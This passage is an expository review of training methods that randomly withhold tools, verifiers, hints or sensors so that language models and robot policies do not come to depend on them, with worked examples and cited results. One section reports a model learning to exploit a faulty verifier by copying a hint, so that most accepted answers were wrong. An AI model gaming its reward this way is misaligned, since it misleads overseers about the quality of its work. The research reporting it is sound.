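# Randomly Withholding Feedback During Training to Prevent Reliance on Verifiers, Tools and Hints

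## What it means to withhold feedback at random, and what would show that it works

A language model can learn to solve arithmetic puzzles with a calculator. It writes an expression, a program computes the value and adds it to the text, and the model continues from there. With enough training, it may solve most puzzles this way. If someone then switches the calculator off, the model can fail almost completely, even on sums it could once do without help, because it keeps writing expressions for the calculator and never reaches a solution.

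Randomly withholding feedback is a training method meant to prevent that kind of dependence. The trainer switches the help off on a random fraction of training attempts, so the system practices both with and without it. The help can also be a hint, the output of a test suite, a tool for zooming into a picture or an extra sensor on a robot. A *feedback channel* is any input of this sort that a trainer can withhold.

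The method descends from dropout, which Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) proposed for ordinary neural networks in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. Units in a network tend to become useful only in combination with particular other units. Dropout leaves out each hidden unit with probability 0.5 every time the network sees a training case, so no unit can depend on the others being present. On a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best comparable network had made 160 errors. Dropout reduced that to about 130, and to about 110 when Hinton and colleagues also blanked a random 20% of the pixels. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, later dropped whole sensors from a simulated racing car, but for a different purpose. Hinton and colleagues wanted a network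 that did better with everything working, so they switched every unit back on for the test. Someone who withholds a calculator during training mostly wants to know how the model performs without it afterward.

### Policies, episodes and rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score, called the *reward*. The system being trained is the *policy*, a rule that maps each observation to an action. One complete attempt at a task is an *episode* or *rollout*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that observes the temperature of a room, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it acts at random. Over many episodes, the choices that led to reward become more frequent, and it learns to heat the room when the room is cold. For a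 language model that answers a single question, the question is the observation, the whole answer is the action, and the reward usually comes once, at the end. In mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from a *verifier*, which is a program, a test suite or another model that judges whether an answer or a step is correct.

A raw score is hard to learn from, since a correct answer to an easy question is no great achievement. Group-based methods get round this by having the policy attempt the same problem several times and comparing the attempts. One of them is RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to language models. It measures each attempt against the average of the others in its group of G:

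advantage of attempt i = r_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

If one of four attempts is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong one has 0 − 1/3 = −1/3, so training makes the right attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the average reward of the whole group instead of the average of the other attempts, and in its standard form also divides by the spread of the rewards. Lambert shows that without that division, GRPO's advantages equal those of RLOO up to a constant factor.

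If all the attempts in a group fail, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that problem. *MulFeRL* (2026) treats this as a main cause of stalled training, and it is also the main argument for offering help at all. For example, a weak policy may fail all eight attempts at a hard puzzle without a calculator, but with one it might succeed at least once and have a success to learn from.

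If the trainer decides at random, separately for each attempt, whether to withhold feedback, aided and unaided attempts end up in the same group. An unaided attempt then scores poorly relative to the others even when the policy did as well as it could. With the leave-one-out average, this evens out over many groups because the average doesn't depend on the attempt being judged, but it makes learning noisier.

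### The two roles of a verifier

Sierra and Xie, in *Using, Learning, and Removing Tools*, trained a small model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four given numbers to reach a target. When the model writes a calculator call, the environment appends the result, and the model reads it before continuing. Once the answer is complete, a verifier checks that the expression uses each number exactly once and equals the target. The verdict becomes the reward but, unlike the calculator's result, is never an input to the model.

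In that set-up, different programs provide the feedback and the score, but one program can do both. A test suite can print its failures into the conversation, where the policy reads them and revises its code, and the same suite can then score the final version. *MulFeRL* uses r for the verifier's reward and f for the verbal feedback supplied in a turn, a distinction worth keeping even when one program produces both.

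Random withholding removes feedback from the policy's input but normally keeps the reward. In a coding task, for example, the policy writes its code without seeing any test results, and the trainer still uses the test suite to score the code at the end. If the trainer also withheld the score, the policy would learn nothing from the episode.

Withholding feedback therefore does not protect against a faulty verifier. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model to replace a string of digits according to set rules. An answer was correct only if every digit was right, but the verifier checked only the last two. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The model never saw a verdict during an attempt,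 so the verifier's feedback was in effect always withheld, and the model still learned to exploit the verifier.

The experiment complicates this a little because each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the correct last two digits, and the policy could earn full reward by copying it. A trainer could have prevented the copying by withholding the hint. But the verifier would still have given full reward to any answer with the correct last two digits, which are easier to get right than a whole string.

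Moya and colleagues also proved that such errors cannot, in general, be detected from the training record. With the same verifier, a task on which every accepted answer is correct and a task on which many are wrong produce the same prompts, answers and verdicts. New information about correctness did help. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and corrected the training accordingly, 95.2% of the answers were correct.

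*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier noise, reports that random verifier errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. It also describes a verifier working without reference answers that went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger. A policy trained with a faulty verifier may therefore have learned the wrong task even if it performs well without feedback.

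### What the policy maximises

Let p be the *withholding probability*, the chance that the feedback channel is off. Some papers give the availability, 1 − p, instead. Write J_on for the policy's average reward when the channel is on and J_off for its average reward when the channel is off. Training with random withholding then maximises

J(p) = (1 − p) · J_on + p · J_off

At p = 0, this is ordinary training with help always available, and at p = 1 the policy never gets help. Between these values, p sets the relative weight of J_on and J_off. At p = 0.2, a point of J_on counts four times as much as a point of J_off, so a modest improvement with the tool can raise the policy's overall score even if its unaided ability falls a good deal.

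*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) defines the same two quantities for each task, as the chance of success with (J_on) and without (J_off) *privileged information*, which is available in training but not in use. Its method provides this information only on tasks the policy mostly fails, so withholding depends on difficulty rather than chance. The information must also raise the chance of success appreciably on those tasks. If J_on and J_off are equal at the start, there is no dependence for withholding to prevent.

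The trainer can hold p fixed or change it on a schedule (*annealing*). Usually p starts at 0 and ends at 1, so the policy has help while it is weak and trains only on J_off by the end. The drawback is that the last stage does not reward good use of the tool.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents to serve simulated users and masked part of what those users would otherwise have said, on several schedules. Some runs kept the masking rate fixed, at values up to 0.4. A mixed run rotated through 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and a curriculum raised the rate from 0 in the first epoch to 0.4 in the eighth. With a 4-billion-parameter model on the benchmark τ²-bench, the mixture and the curriculum scored within 3 points of a policy trained only on unmasked users when all were tested with unmasked users. With masked users, they scored 2.0 and 1.0 points higher than that policy, which is within noise.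 With a 2-billion-parameter model on a different benchmark, ToolWOZ, both schedules lowered the score with unmasked users by 9 to 11 points and did not improve it with masked users.

These numbers are discouraging, but they may not apply to calculators. The facts a user leaves out are *information-bound* help, meaning that the policy's input lacks them and the policy can get them only by asking. A calculator gives *computation-bound* help, which a good enough policy could work out for itself from the numbers in its input.

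A trainer can also choose whether to draw once per episode, so that the channel is on or off throughout, or again at every call. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) draws at every call to a visual tool. Each request goes through with a probability that starts at one and falls, and when a request is blocked, the model has to continue from its own guess at what the tool would have returned. The same p leaves far fewer episodes with full feedback when it applies per call. If an attempt needs five calls and p is 0.2, all five go through only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time, compared with 80% under a single draw per episode.

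### A worked example

Suppose a policy can solve a puzzle unaided with probability 0.60. If it relies on a tool, it succeeds with probability 0.95 when the tool is available and always fails when it is missing. The trainer decides at random, once per episode, whether the tool is available.

Everything now turns on whether the policy can tell, before it commits to a course of action, that the tool is off. Call it *hidden absence* if it cannot. A policy that relies on the tool then earns 0.95(1 − p) on average, and one that works unaided earns 0.60 whatever p is. The two are equal when

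0.95(1 − p) = 0.60, so p = 1 − 0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.37

Below that value, training favours reliance. At p = 0.2, the relying policy still scores 0.76, more than the unaided policy's 0.60, but its *feedback-free performance*, the score with the channel off, is 0. Withholding feedback in a fifth of the episodes has not made the policy any more independent. At p = 0.5, the relying policy scores 0.475, so training favours the unaided policy. A policy that relies on the tool some of the time scores between the two, so partial reliance is never the best option.

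The threshold depends on the policy's skill. If the unaided success rate is 0.30 instead of 0.60, the threshold rises to about 0.68, so a beginner has more reason to rely on the tool than a competent policy. The threshold also depends on the unit of withholding. If using the tool takes five calls that must all work, and the trainer draws separately for each, a policy with an unaided success rate of 0.60 does better without the tool from about p = 0.09.

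Under *visible absence*, the policy's input shows from the start whether the tool is available. A trainer can do this by leaving the tool's description out of the prompt or, as Liu and colleagues did with their sensors, by giving the network a list of which ones are on. The best policy uses the tool when it is present and works without it otherwise. This policy earns 0.95(1 − p) + 0.60p, which is 0.88 at p = 0.2. It beats both of the simpler policies for every p between 0 and 1, so p does not have to exceed a threshold.

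A small p, the fraction of episodes that are unaided, still limits practice at the unaided skill. At p = 0.1, a run of 10,000 episodes contains about 1,000 unaided ones. A small p also weakens the incentive to learn the skill. At p = 0.01, raising the unaided success rate from 0 to 0.60 adds only 0.006 to the average reward, which training could easily miss among the noise. So when p is small, the policy that training finds may fall noticeably short of the best policy in principle.

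Many real cases fall between hidden and visible withholding. Suppose a policy calls the tool, gets nothing back, and recovers with probability 0.40. Reliance then has an expected score of 0.95(1 − p) + 0.40p, and full independence scores higher only when p is above about 0.64. The possibility of recovery makes reliance more attractive but also less dangerous, because the policy now scores 0.40 without feedback.

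### Three ways of training, two ways of testing

To find out whether withholding worked, an experimenter needs policies trained under three conditions: help always on, help sometimes withheld, and help always off. The experimenter then tests each policy with the help on and with it off. The *always-off baseline* must be the same model, trained for the same length of time without ever having the feedback channel. If training found the best policy each time and the always-on policy had come to rely on the tool, the scores in the worked example would be as follows.

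| Training | Tested with the tool | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Always on (p = 0) | 0.95 | 0 |
| Withheld at p = 0.2, absence hidden | 0.95 | 0 |
| Withheld at p = 0.5, absence hidden | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Withheld at any p between 0 and 1, absence visible | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Always off (p = 1) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The baseline in the last row, a policy trained without the tool, is needed to judge whether withholding helps. A paper that left it out and reported only the always-on policy and the one trained at p = 0.5 with hidden absence would show feedback-free performance rising from 0 to 0.60, even though training without the tool produces the same policy. With visible absence, withholding produces a real gain when the tool is available, where the policy beats the baseline by 0.35. Without the tool, the two perform equally well.

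The example fixes the unaided skill at 0.60, so no schedule could raise the second column any higher. In actual training the skill can grow, and early help might make it grow faster. If a policy trained with withholding outperforms the always-off baseline when both work unaided, that is evidence of *internalisation*, meaning that the policy has learned to do what the feedback channel used to do for it. Without the baseline, ordinary improvement from more training could be mistaken for an effect of the method.

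Gains in unaided skill after training with a tool may not be due to the tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained models to crop and zoom into images, then repeated the same 200-step training without the tool. For both models tested, accuracy in the no-tool run closely tracked the tool-trained model's accuracy when it worked without the tool. The models would therefore have gained about as much unaided skill without training on the tool. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) made a similar comparison. An agent that was never allowed to use its zoom tool reached 58.1%, 1.1% below an agent that used the tool early in training and later stopped. The paper interprets the early tool use as a scaffold for learning. That could be right, but a gap this small could also come from random variation between runs.

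The always-on row needs measuring as well, because dependence is not automatic. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models to use tools and then tested them without tools on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One went from 91.6 to 91.4 and the other from 85.3 to 85.6. Withholding could not have rescued those models from a collapse, since there was none. (The comparison there is with the models before training, so it leaves open how far the same amount of tool-free training would have raised them.)

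A test can switch the tool off in more than one way. *PRIOR* (2026) deletes the tool descriptions from the prompt, so the policy can see that it has no tools, and subtracts the resulting accuracy from the accuracy with tools over 6,431 questions. Another way is to keep the descriptions but block the calls. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* rejects blocking as a baseline on the ground that it artificially handicaps the policy and so makes the tool look more valuable than it is. That seems right for measuring what a policy can do unaided. Blocking is also useful for testing how the policy would handle an outage in deployment, because the description usually stays in the prompt when a tool fails.

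Many papers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, but picking out the correct answer takes a verifier. Sierra and Xie's calculator-trained model solved 54% of test puzzles with a single answer. When they sampled 16 answers and returned the first whose calculator result matched the target, it solved 78%, the same as its pass@16. A high pass@16 with the tool off therefore includes successes that a user without a verifier might never find, so pass@1 is the safer measure of performance without feedback.

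## Driving and robot policies trained with sensors dropped

A robot policy trained with a sensor can perform worse without it than a policy that never had it. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) measured this with depth cameras, which record the distance to each point in the picture. Real depth cameras leave holes, which are pixels with no distance reading. Three policies were trained on depth images without holes, then tested with holes at the rate of a real camera. Two of them did worse than a policy trained only on colour images, the always-off baseline for depth, by 27.1 and 14.2 percentage points. The third trailed by 4.1 points, which could be chance. The two with the larger deficits had taken the most information from depth when it was complete.

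The usual remedy is *modality dropout*, which blanks a whole input stream (a modality), such as a camera, microphone or laser scanner, on a random share of training examples. Ordinary dropout blanks single neurons or pixels, which almost never removes a whole camera, so the network gets almost no practice working without one.

The method goes back to *ModDrop*, in which Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015) built a network to recognise Italian conversational gestures from video of the hands, body pose and sound. They first trained a separate network on each channel, then joined the networks and trained them together while blanking each channel with probability 0.1 (modality dropout). When every channel was present, accuracy was 96.8% with or without modality dropout. When body pose was missing, accuracy was 92.8% with modality dropout and 38.4% without it. When sound was missing, the figures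 were 92.6% and 84.1%.

Neverova and colleagues also trained networks on only video and pose, without sound. These networks scored between 0.856 and 0.868, depending on the time scale, on the Jaccard index, which measures how well the predicted gestures overlap in time with the real ones. The network trained with modality dropout scored slightly lower with the sound off, at 0.854, and reached 0.880 with the sound on.

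### Why it depends on overlap between channels

Neverova and colleagues also worked out what modality dropout does to the weights of a simple one-layer network. Writing p for the withholding probability, and with some approximations, the average training error becomes

error with dropout ≈ (1 − p) · E − c · p(1 − p) · S

Here E is the error with every channel present, and c is a positive factor. S is the sum of the products of all pairs of weighted inputs from different channels, where a weighted input is an input multiplied by its weight.

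If two channels vary independently around zero, their products average roughly zero, so S nearly vanishes and dropout does little except scale the error. If the channels are correlated, training can lower the error by giving them weights that push the output in the same direction, which makes S larger. Either channel can then partly stand in for the other. Modality dropout therefore relies on *redundancy*, the information that channels share.

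Neverova and colleagues tested modality dropout on handwritten digits by cutting each picture into quarters and treating each quarter as a separate sensor. With one quarter covered, modality dropout reduced the error rate from 10.7% to 2.3%. With three covered, which makes some digits look much the same, it reduced the error rate from 68.0% to 24.9%.

### Sensor Dropout in a racing simulator

A gesture classifier learns from a fixed set of recordings, but a reinforcement learning policy produces its own data by acting. Liu and colleagues therefore argued that pretraining a separate network for each sensor, as in *ModDrop*, could prepare the networks for different situations from one another. Their version, *Sensor Dropout*, trains all the parts together from the start.

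The experiments use TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, with a single car on an empty track. The policy controls steering and acceleration and has three sensors. The first gives ten physical readings, including speed, position on the track and wheel rotation. The second is a laser scanner with 19 beams spread over the half circle in front of the car, and the third is a small colour camera.

An on/off vector describes which sensors are working. For example, (1, 0, 1) means that the physical readings and the camera are on and the laser is off. Liu and colleagues exclude (0, 0, 0), which would leave the car without sensor input, and draw from the other seven vectors, all equally likely at the start of training. Each sensor is off in three of the seven, so its withholding probability is 3/7, or about 0.43, and all three are on in only one draw out of seven. Switching each sensor off independently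 with probability 0.5 would have produced (0, 0, 0) one time in eight.

The next step corrects for the missing input. Each sensor first passes through its own layers, which turn it into a list of numbers called features. The network then multiplies the features that remain by

α = (number of features from all sensors) / (number of features from the sensors that are on)

so that the layers above receive a total of roughly the usual size. The camera supplies 87.9% of the features. With the camera off, α is 1/0.121, or about 8.3, whereas losing the laser hardly changes it.

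Finally, the network receives the on/off vector as an extra input, so it can identify which sensors are missing. This assumes that another part of the car has detected the fault. Liu and colleagues assumed this when they tested sensor failure by blocking sensors and applying the same rescaling. Their results do not cover a camera that freezes on an old picture, which would still be marked as on.

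They used two learning algorithms. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate how much reward will follow from them. NAF (normalized advantage function) learns an estimate of reward whose mathematical form makes the best action easy to find. An optional penalty applies when the policy would act differently depending on which sensors were on. It pulls the actions for all sensor combinations towards those of the combination that currently looks best.

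Liu and colleagues report the scores for each combination of sensors in a bar chart without numbers, but the pattern is clear enough. Policies trained with no dropout, or with ordinary dropout, did far worse once they lost the camera. The policy trained with Sensor Dropout could still drive with both camera and laser off, using only the ten physical readings. When all sensors were on, the learning curves ended slightly lower with Sensor Dropout than without it, though the later comparison of sensor combinations showed no apparent loss.

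The actions also became more consistent across sensor combinations. With DDPG, Sensor Dropout cut the variance of the steering command from 0.333 to 0.030, and adding the extra penalty made little further difference. With NAF, Sensor Dropout cut the variance from 0.118 to 0.082, and adding the penalty cut it to 0.014.

The only table of driving scores covers noisy sensors. Noise lowered the Sensor Dropout policy's score by 9.8% and the comparison system's by 51.7%. But the comparison system consisted of three single-sensor policies and a controller that chose among them, so we can't attribute the gap to dropout alone. Those single-sensor policies would have made good always-off baselines, but Liu and colleagues compared only how quickly they learned and gave no figures comparing them with the Sensor Dropout policy running on the same single sensor. The experiment therefore supports the claim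 that dropout prevents collapse, but it doesn't show whether dropout produces a better laser-only driver than training on the laser alone.

### Dropping the input that dominates

When a car drives alone on a simulated track, several sensors measure its position, so the others can easily make up for one that is missing. A robot arm picking up a bottle depends much more on its cameras. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a real two-armed robot on six manipulation tasks, including closing a zipper and folding a towel. The policy learned to imitate a person operating the robot, using 100 demonstrations of each task. Its inputs were a written instruction, pictures from three cameras, and the electric currents in the arm motors, which reflect contact with objects.

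Shikada and colleagues first estimate which input the policy depends on most. The policy is a transformer, a network that divides its input into pieces called tokens and gives each token a weight, called *attention*, when computing its output. They average the attention over all layers and add it up separately for language, vision and motor currents, giving three shares that sum to 1. In a policy trained in the ordinary way, vision has by far the largest share.

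At each training step, the method blanks the input that had the largest share at the previous step, in a randomly chosen fraction of the examples. The reasoning is that losing the dominant input does the most damage, while choosing at random would often withhold inputs the policy hardly uses. The fraction rises from 0 to 0.6 early in training and returns to 0 over the last fifth, so the policy finishes training with all its inputs available. Throughout training, an entropy regularisation term in the objective rewards an even spread of attention.

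In the vision-loss test, the policy had a 10% chance of losing all three cameras at once each time it planned its next short series of movements. Shikada and colleagues ran five trials of each task.

| Training | Successes with all inputs | Successes with intermittent vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Random modality dropout | 4 of 30 | not tested |
| Targeted dropout with entropy term | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

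The fall from 14 to 2 is large given that 90% of the plans still had full vision. Part of the reason seems to be that a blind plan can jerk the arm. When a blind plan took over, commands changed by 3.12 times the normal amount in the policy trained without dropout, compared with 2.29 times in the targeted policy.

With so few trials, the results for single tasks mean little. The targeted policy pulled out a plug in three of five attempts with full vision and in all five with interruptions, but this is not good evidence that losing the cameras helped. The same policy failed every attempt to close the zipper, even with full vision, while the ordinary policy succeeded three times with full vision.

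The comparison with random dropout is weaker than the table suggests, because the random version also left out the entropy term. Before any dropout began, that term alone had brought the attention shares to 0.29 for language, 0.37 for vision and 0.34 for the motor currents, and they ended training at the same values. In the random version, vision's share ended at 0.95. The entropy term may therefore explain much of the difference, but no run used it without dropout. The shares are also an imperfect measure, because an earlier layer mixes language and vision before the attention is measured.

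Random dropout does not always damage a robot policy this badly. When *La-JEPA* (2026) removed camera dropout from its training, scores on the ordinary benchmarks stayed the same, but the score on 10,030 altered tasks fell by 4.0 points. The heavy dropout schedule or some other detail of the training may have caused the damage in the experiment by Shikada and colleagues.

Shikada and colleagues also did not train a policy without cameras. Such a policy would probably have failed, because motor currents and a written instruction don't show where a bottle is lying. The robot more likely gets through a brief camera loss because it saw the bottle a moment ago and will see it again shortly. They did not test a camera that fails and stays off.

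### Losing a camera for the whole task

Ismkhan and Bouchahcia (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning*, studied that harder case and reported that an earlier method designed for robustness collapses in it. The earlier method, from *DisDP* (Vanjani, Mattes and colleagues, 2025), splits what each camera contributes into a shared part and a private part. Training pushes the shared parts to match across cameras that view the same moment, so that if one camera fails, the others should still supply the shared information.

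Vanjani and colleagues compared this with the same kind of policy trained normally and with one trained under 10% random modality dropout. One of their benchmarks was LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with one camera facing the scene and another on the robot's hand. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the last column shows the retrieval method of Ismkhan and Bouchahcia.

| LIBERO tasks | Cameras at test | No dropout | 10% random dropout | DisDP | Retrieval |
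|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Both | 75.2 | 51.4 | 81.6 | not reported |
| Object | Hand only | 20.4 | 0.4 | 29.5 | 73.3 |
| Object | Scene only | 1.2 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 67.7 |
| Spatial | Both | 58.0 | 55.2 | 70.1 | not reported |
| Spatial | Hand only | 2.8 | 2.3 | 14.4 | 54.0 |
| Spatial | Scene only | 0.4 | 2.3 | 11.2 | 44.1 |
| Goal | Both | 57.6 | 41.8 | 68.0 | not reported |
| Goal | Hand only | 8.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 70.0 |
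| Goal | Scene only | 1.2 | 0.4 | 20.0 | 70.5 |

The word "collapses" is fair for these tasks, because DisDP always loses more than half of its normal success rate and in one case falls from 68.0% to 0.4%. But the figures for the older methods in Ismkhan and Bouchahcia match those in *DisDP* exactly, so they are one set of measurements and not an independent check.

Random dropout did even worse. It lowered the success rate on all three sets of tasks when both cameras were available, and when one was missing it helped in only one of six cases, by 1.9 points. Vanjani and colleagues concluded that naive modality dropout loses task-relevant information without making the policy robust.

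Their other benchmark, The Colosseum, had four cameras with overlapping views. DisDP succeeded in 89.6% of attempts with every camera on, 63.2% without the right camera, 44.0% without the left camera, 42.0% without the wrist camera and 6.0% without the front camera. The overlap clearly helped, except when the missing camera was the front one, which mattered most.

It did not make random dropout work, though. The dropout policy scored 43.5% with all four cameras and between 0.4% and 16.8% with one missing. Redundancy seems to be necessary but not sufficient. It is hard to say why dropout failed here after working for gestures and racing, because none of these experiments varied one factor at a time. Liu and colleagues withheld each sensor about four times as often, on a much simpler task, and *ModDrop* used the same 10% but first trained a competent network for each channel. The dropout policy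 on The Colosseum did cope better with noise on some cameras. With noise on the wrist camera, it scored 28.0%, compared with 0.8% for the policy trained without dropout.

The retrieval method of Ismkhan and Bouchahcia does not use dropout. It represents each demonstration in its library by three lists of numbers, one for each of two cameras and one for the written instruction. Each camera's list is an average over eight frames spread across the demonstration. At the start of a task, the method computes the same kind of lists from the first observation and finds the demonstrations with the closest lists. A small policy trained by reinforcement learning ranks these candidates, and another network blends the best ones into a series of actions. If a camera is missing, the method finds demonstrations that match on the remaining inputs and uses their images to estimate what that camera would have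 shown.

With one camera missing, its success rates of 44% to 73% are far above those of the other methods, but the comparison is less direct than it appears. The robot replays the chosen actions from beginning to end without looking again, so a camera can only matter at the start. The written instruction is always available and may be enough to identify a demonstration of the right task. Without a score for both cameras or for neither, it is unclear how much the method uses them, and a system that barely depends on its cameras would also score well in this test.

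*Factorizing Diffusion Policies for Observation Modality Prioritization* (2025) presents another alternative, a policy whose design ranks its inputs by priority. The paper reports success rates 40 points higher than those of standard diffusion policies under visual distractors or blocked cameras.

### What a missing verdict has in common with a missing camera

A policy sometimes does best to ignore an unreliable sensor. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) trained policies to move simulated robots and added random noise to one sensor during training. The policy learned to ignore that sensor without performing worse, because the other inputs were enough. A policy trained without the noise reacted strongly to the same sensor, which carried no useful information, so a fault in it could disrupt the robot's movement.

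A language model that loses its verifier usually has no substitute for it. The racing car can still measure the distance to the edge of the track with its laser when it loses its camera, but a coding model that loses its test suite has nothing else in its input that shows whether the program passes. If the task description is complete, the test results are computation-bound help, because the model could work them out by tracing the program by hand. It has to learn that skill, however, which is much harder than switching to another sensor. If the tests contain requirements that the description leaves out, such as the expected format of a date, the help is information-bound, and the model can at best learn which format is most common and guess.

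## Privileged information dropout in a grid world

Modality dropout works when another sensor carries much the same information as the missing one. A simulator can also supply information that no sensor provides, such as a map of the whole building. *Privileged information dropout* uses such a map only during training, to determine how much random noise to add to the features of the policy's ordinary input. This avoids dependence on the map because the policy never receives it as input.

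Lambert, Sener and Savarese (2018), in *Deep Learning under Privileged Information Using Heteroscedastic Dropout*, devised the method for recognising objects in photographs. The ordinary input x was the photograph, and the privileged input x* was a copy with the background blacked out. Kamienny, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2020), in *Privileged Information Dropout in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it for agents that act. In their version, the rest of the network receives the features

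z = h(x) ⊙ Lognormal(0, h*(x*))

h(x) is the features that one part of the network computes from the ordinary input, and ⊙ multiplies each feature by its own random number. Each number is e raised to a power drawn from a bell curve centred on 0. Another part of the network, h*, takes the privileged input and sets the variance of the bell curve, between 0 and 1. At variance 0, the multiplier is exactly 1, so the feature is unchanged. At variance 1, about a third of the multipliers fall below 0.37 or above 2.7, which makes the feature hard to use.

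The method uses the privileged input throughout training, so it has no withholding probability. At test time, the experimenter sets every variance to 0 and ignores the privileged input.

Removing the noise at test time can shift the features a little. Lambert and colleagues used noise with a mean of 1, so removing it left each feature at its average value. Kamienny and colleagues used log-normal noise with a median of 1 but a mean that can be as high as 1.65, so features tend to be smaller at test time than in training. They do not discuss whether this affected their results.

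### Why noise might help

The motive comes from the theory of the *information bottleneck*. A good internal representation keeps whatever helps to predict the answer and discards the rest, since a detail that happens to accompany the right answer in training may not do so later. Training therefore minimises

prediction error + β · (information about the input that z retains)

where β sets the price of each bit of information. Noise destroys information, so the β term favours noise everywhere, while the prediction error favours leaving useful features clean. The network ends up putting most of its noise on features that matter little. The privileged input helps to identify them. With the background blacked out, for instance, it is much easier to tell that a patch of grass is not part of the dog.

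The method of Lambert and colleagues raised accuracy from 37.85% to 42.30% with 75,000 training photographs. Fixed-strength noise without privileged input reached only 38.80%, so most of the gain came from the blacked-out copies. The method gave no gain with 200,000 or 600,000 photographs, which suggests that privileged input speeds up learning without raising final accuracy. Training broke down numerically without the β term.

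Only some examples need the privileged input. In a translation task where this input was a photograph of the scene each sentence described, providing photographs for 2% of the sentences helped about as much as providing them for all.

### Three rooms and a small window

In Kamienny and colleagues' grid world, an agent moves through three linked rooms, each 6×6 squares. It starts at a random place in the left or centre room, sees only the 5×5 squares around it, and has 100 steps to reach a goal. The reward is −0.1 for each step and 10 for reaching the goal, so the total is 8 for a route of 20 steps and −10 if the agent never arrives. The privileged input is a picture of all three rooms.

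The agent is a deep recurrent Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each possible move and has a memory that carries over from step to step. Trained on the small view alone, it serves as the always-off baseline. Kamienny and colleagues compared privileged information dropout with this plain agent and four others:

- An auxiliary-task agent also had to reconstruct the full picture at every step.
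- A distillation agent learned to copy the outputs of a teacher network that had the full picture.
- An information-dropout agent had noise too, but its own small view set the amount.
- A naive-dropout agent used the full picture in training, with noise that followed a fixed schedule over the first 3,000 episodes.

Kamienny and colleagues trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and repeated the training with five random seeds. They then tested the agents from every possible starting square, without giving them the full picture.

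Privileged information dropout did best, coming closest to an agent that had full information in both training and testing. Only these two consistently reached the goal from anywhere. The others failed from the left room, which is farthest from the goal. The results are given as learning curves without a table of scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly.

Information dropout did no better than the plain agent, so noise alone cannot explain the gain. Kamienny and colleagues also tried using a picture of the current room, with the correct exit coloured blue, as the privileged input. The agent then learned faster and did equally well in the end. With the picture of all three rooms, performance depended heavily on β.

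The method beat the always-off baseline when both worked unaided, which is the comparison used throughout this subject. This is a stronger result than Liu and colleagues reported for their racing car. But Kamienny and colleagues did not test how the agent trained with the full picture performed without it, so it is unclear how much dependence there was to prevent. The method's agent also gets no benefit from the full picture after training, even if it is available.

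It is not clear why the method worked. Kamienny and colleagues suspected that it gave the agent a better record of its position. To check, they trained linear classifiers to predict the position from each agent's memory. Accuracy was 88.8% for privileged information dropout, 90.1% for the plain agent and 94.8% for the auxiliary-task agent. The auxiliary-task agent thus had the clearest record of its position but still failed from the left room. The agent trained with privileged information dropout was the most successful, though its record was no clearer than the plain agent's. Perhaps the noise improved exploration, but they did not test this.

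### The poor result of naive dropout

The most important result for withholding feedback on a schedule is that the naive-dropout agent did poorly across starting positions and random seeds. Kamienny and colleagues take this as support for letting the privileged input control the noise. The result also shows that fading out a helpful input does not guarantee a policy that performs well without it.

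How strong a warning this is against annealing depends on what the agent experienced in training, which the paper describes only briefly. The noise rose from 0 to 1 over 3,000 episodes. If 1 means that the full picture was completely gone, the agent had 7,000 episodes to practise without it and still did badly. If 1 is the variance of the noise, the picture may have remained partly readable until the end of training and disappeared only at the test. In that case, training never fully withheld the help, and the result would be weak evidence about annealing. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the noise acts on the features of the small view, as in the formula, or on those of the full picture. It reports only one schedule.

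Annealing has worked on Mahjong, a much larger problem in which each player's tiles are hidden from the others. *Suphx* (2020) first trained an "oracle" that could see everyone's tiles and the tiles still to be drawn, then randomly blanked more and more of this hidden information until none was left. After 1.5 million training games each, the resulting agent ranked higher than one trained without the oracle stage.

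After removing the hidden tiles, the developers cut the learning rate to a tenth and rejected training examples on which the current policy had moved too far from the one that produced them. Without these two measures, further training was unstable and brought no improvement. Kamienny and colleagues mention nothing similar, so their naive agent may have failed because it lacked such measures.

Weigand, Klink and colleagues also tried annealing, on simulated robots and other control tasks, in *Reinforcement Learning using Guided Observability* (2021). They gave the policy the full state at first, then withheld part of it in a growing share of the training samples, and in all samples during the second half of training. A flag in the input showed whether the full state was present. The table gives average scores over 50 random seeds for the learning algorithm COPOS. Higher is better, and the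 last two columns are for tasks with part of the state missing.

| Task | Full state throughout | Never full state | Full state annealed away |
|---|---|---|---|
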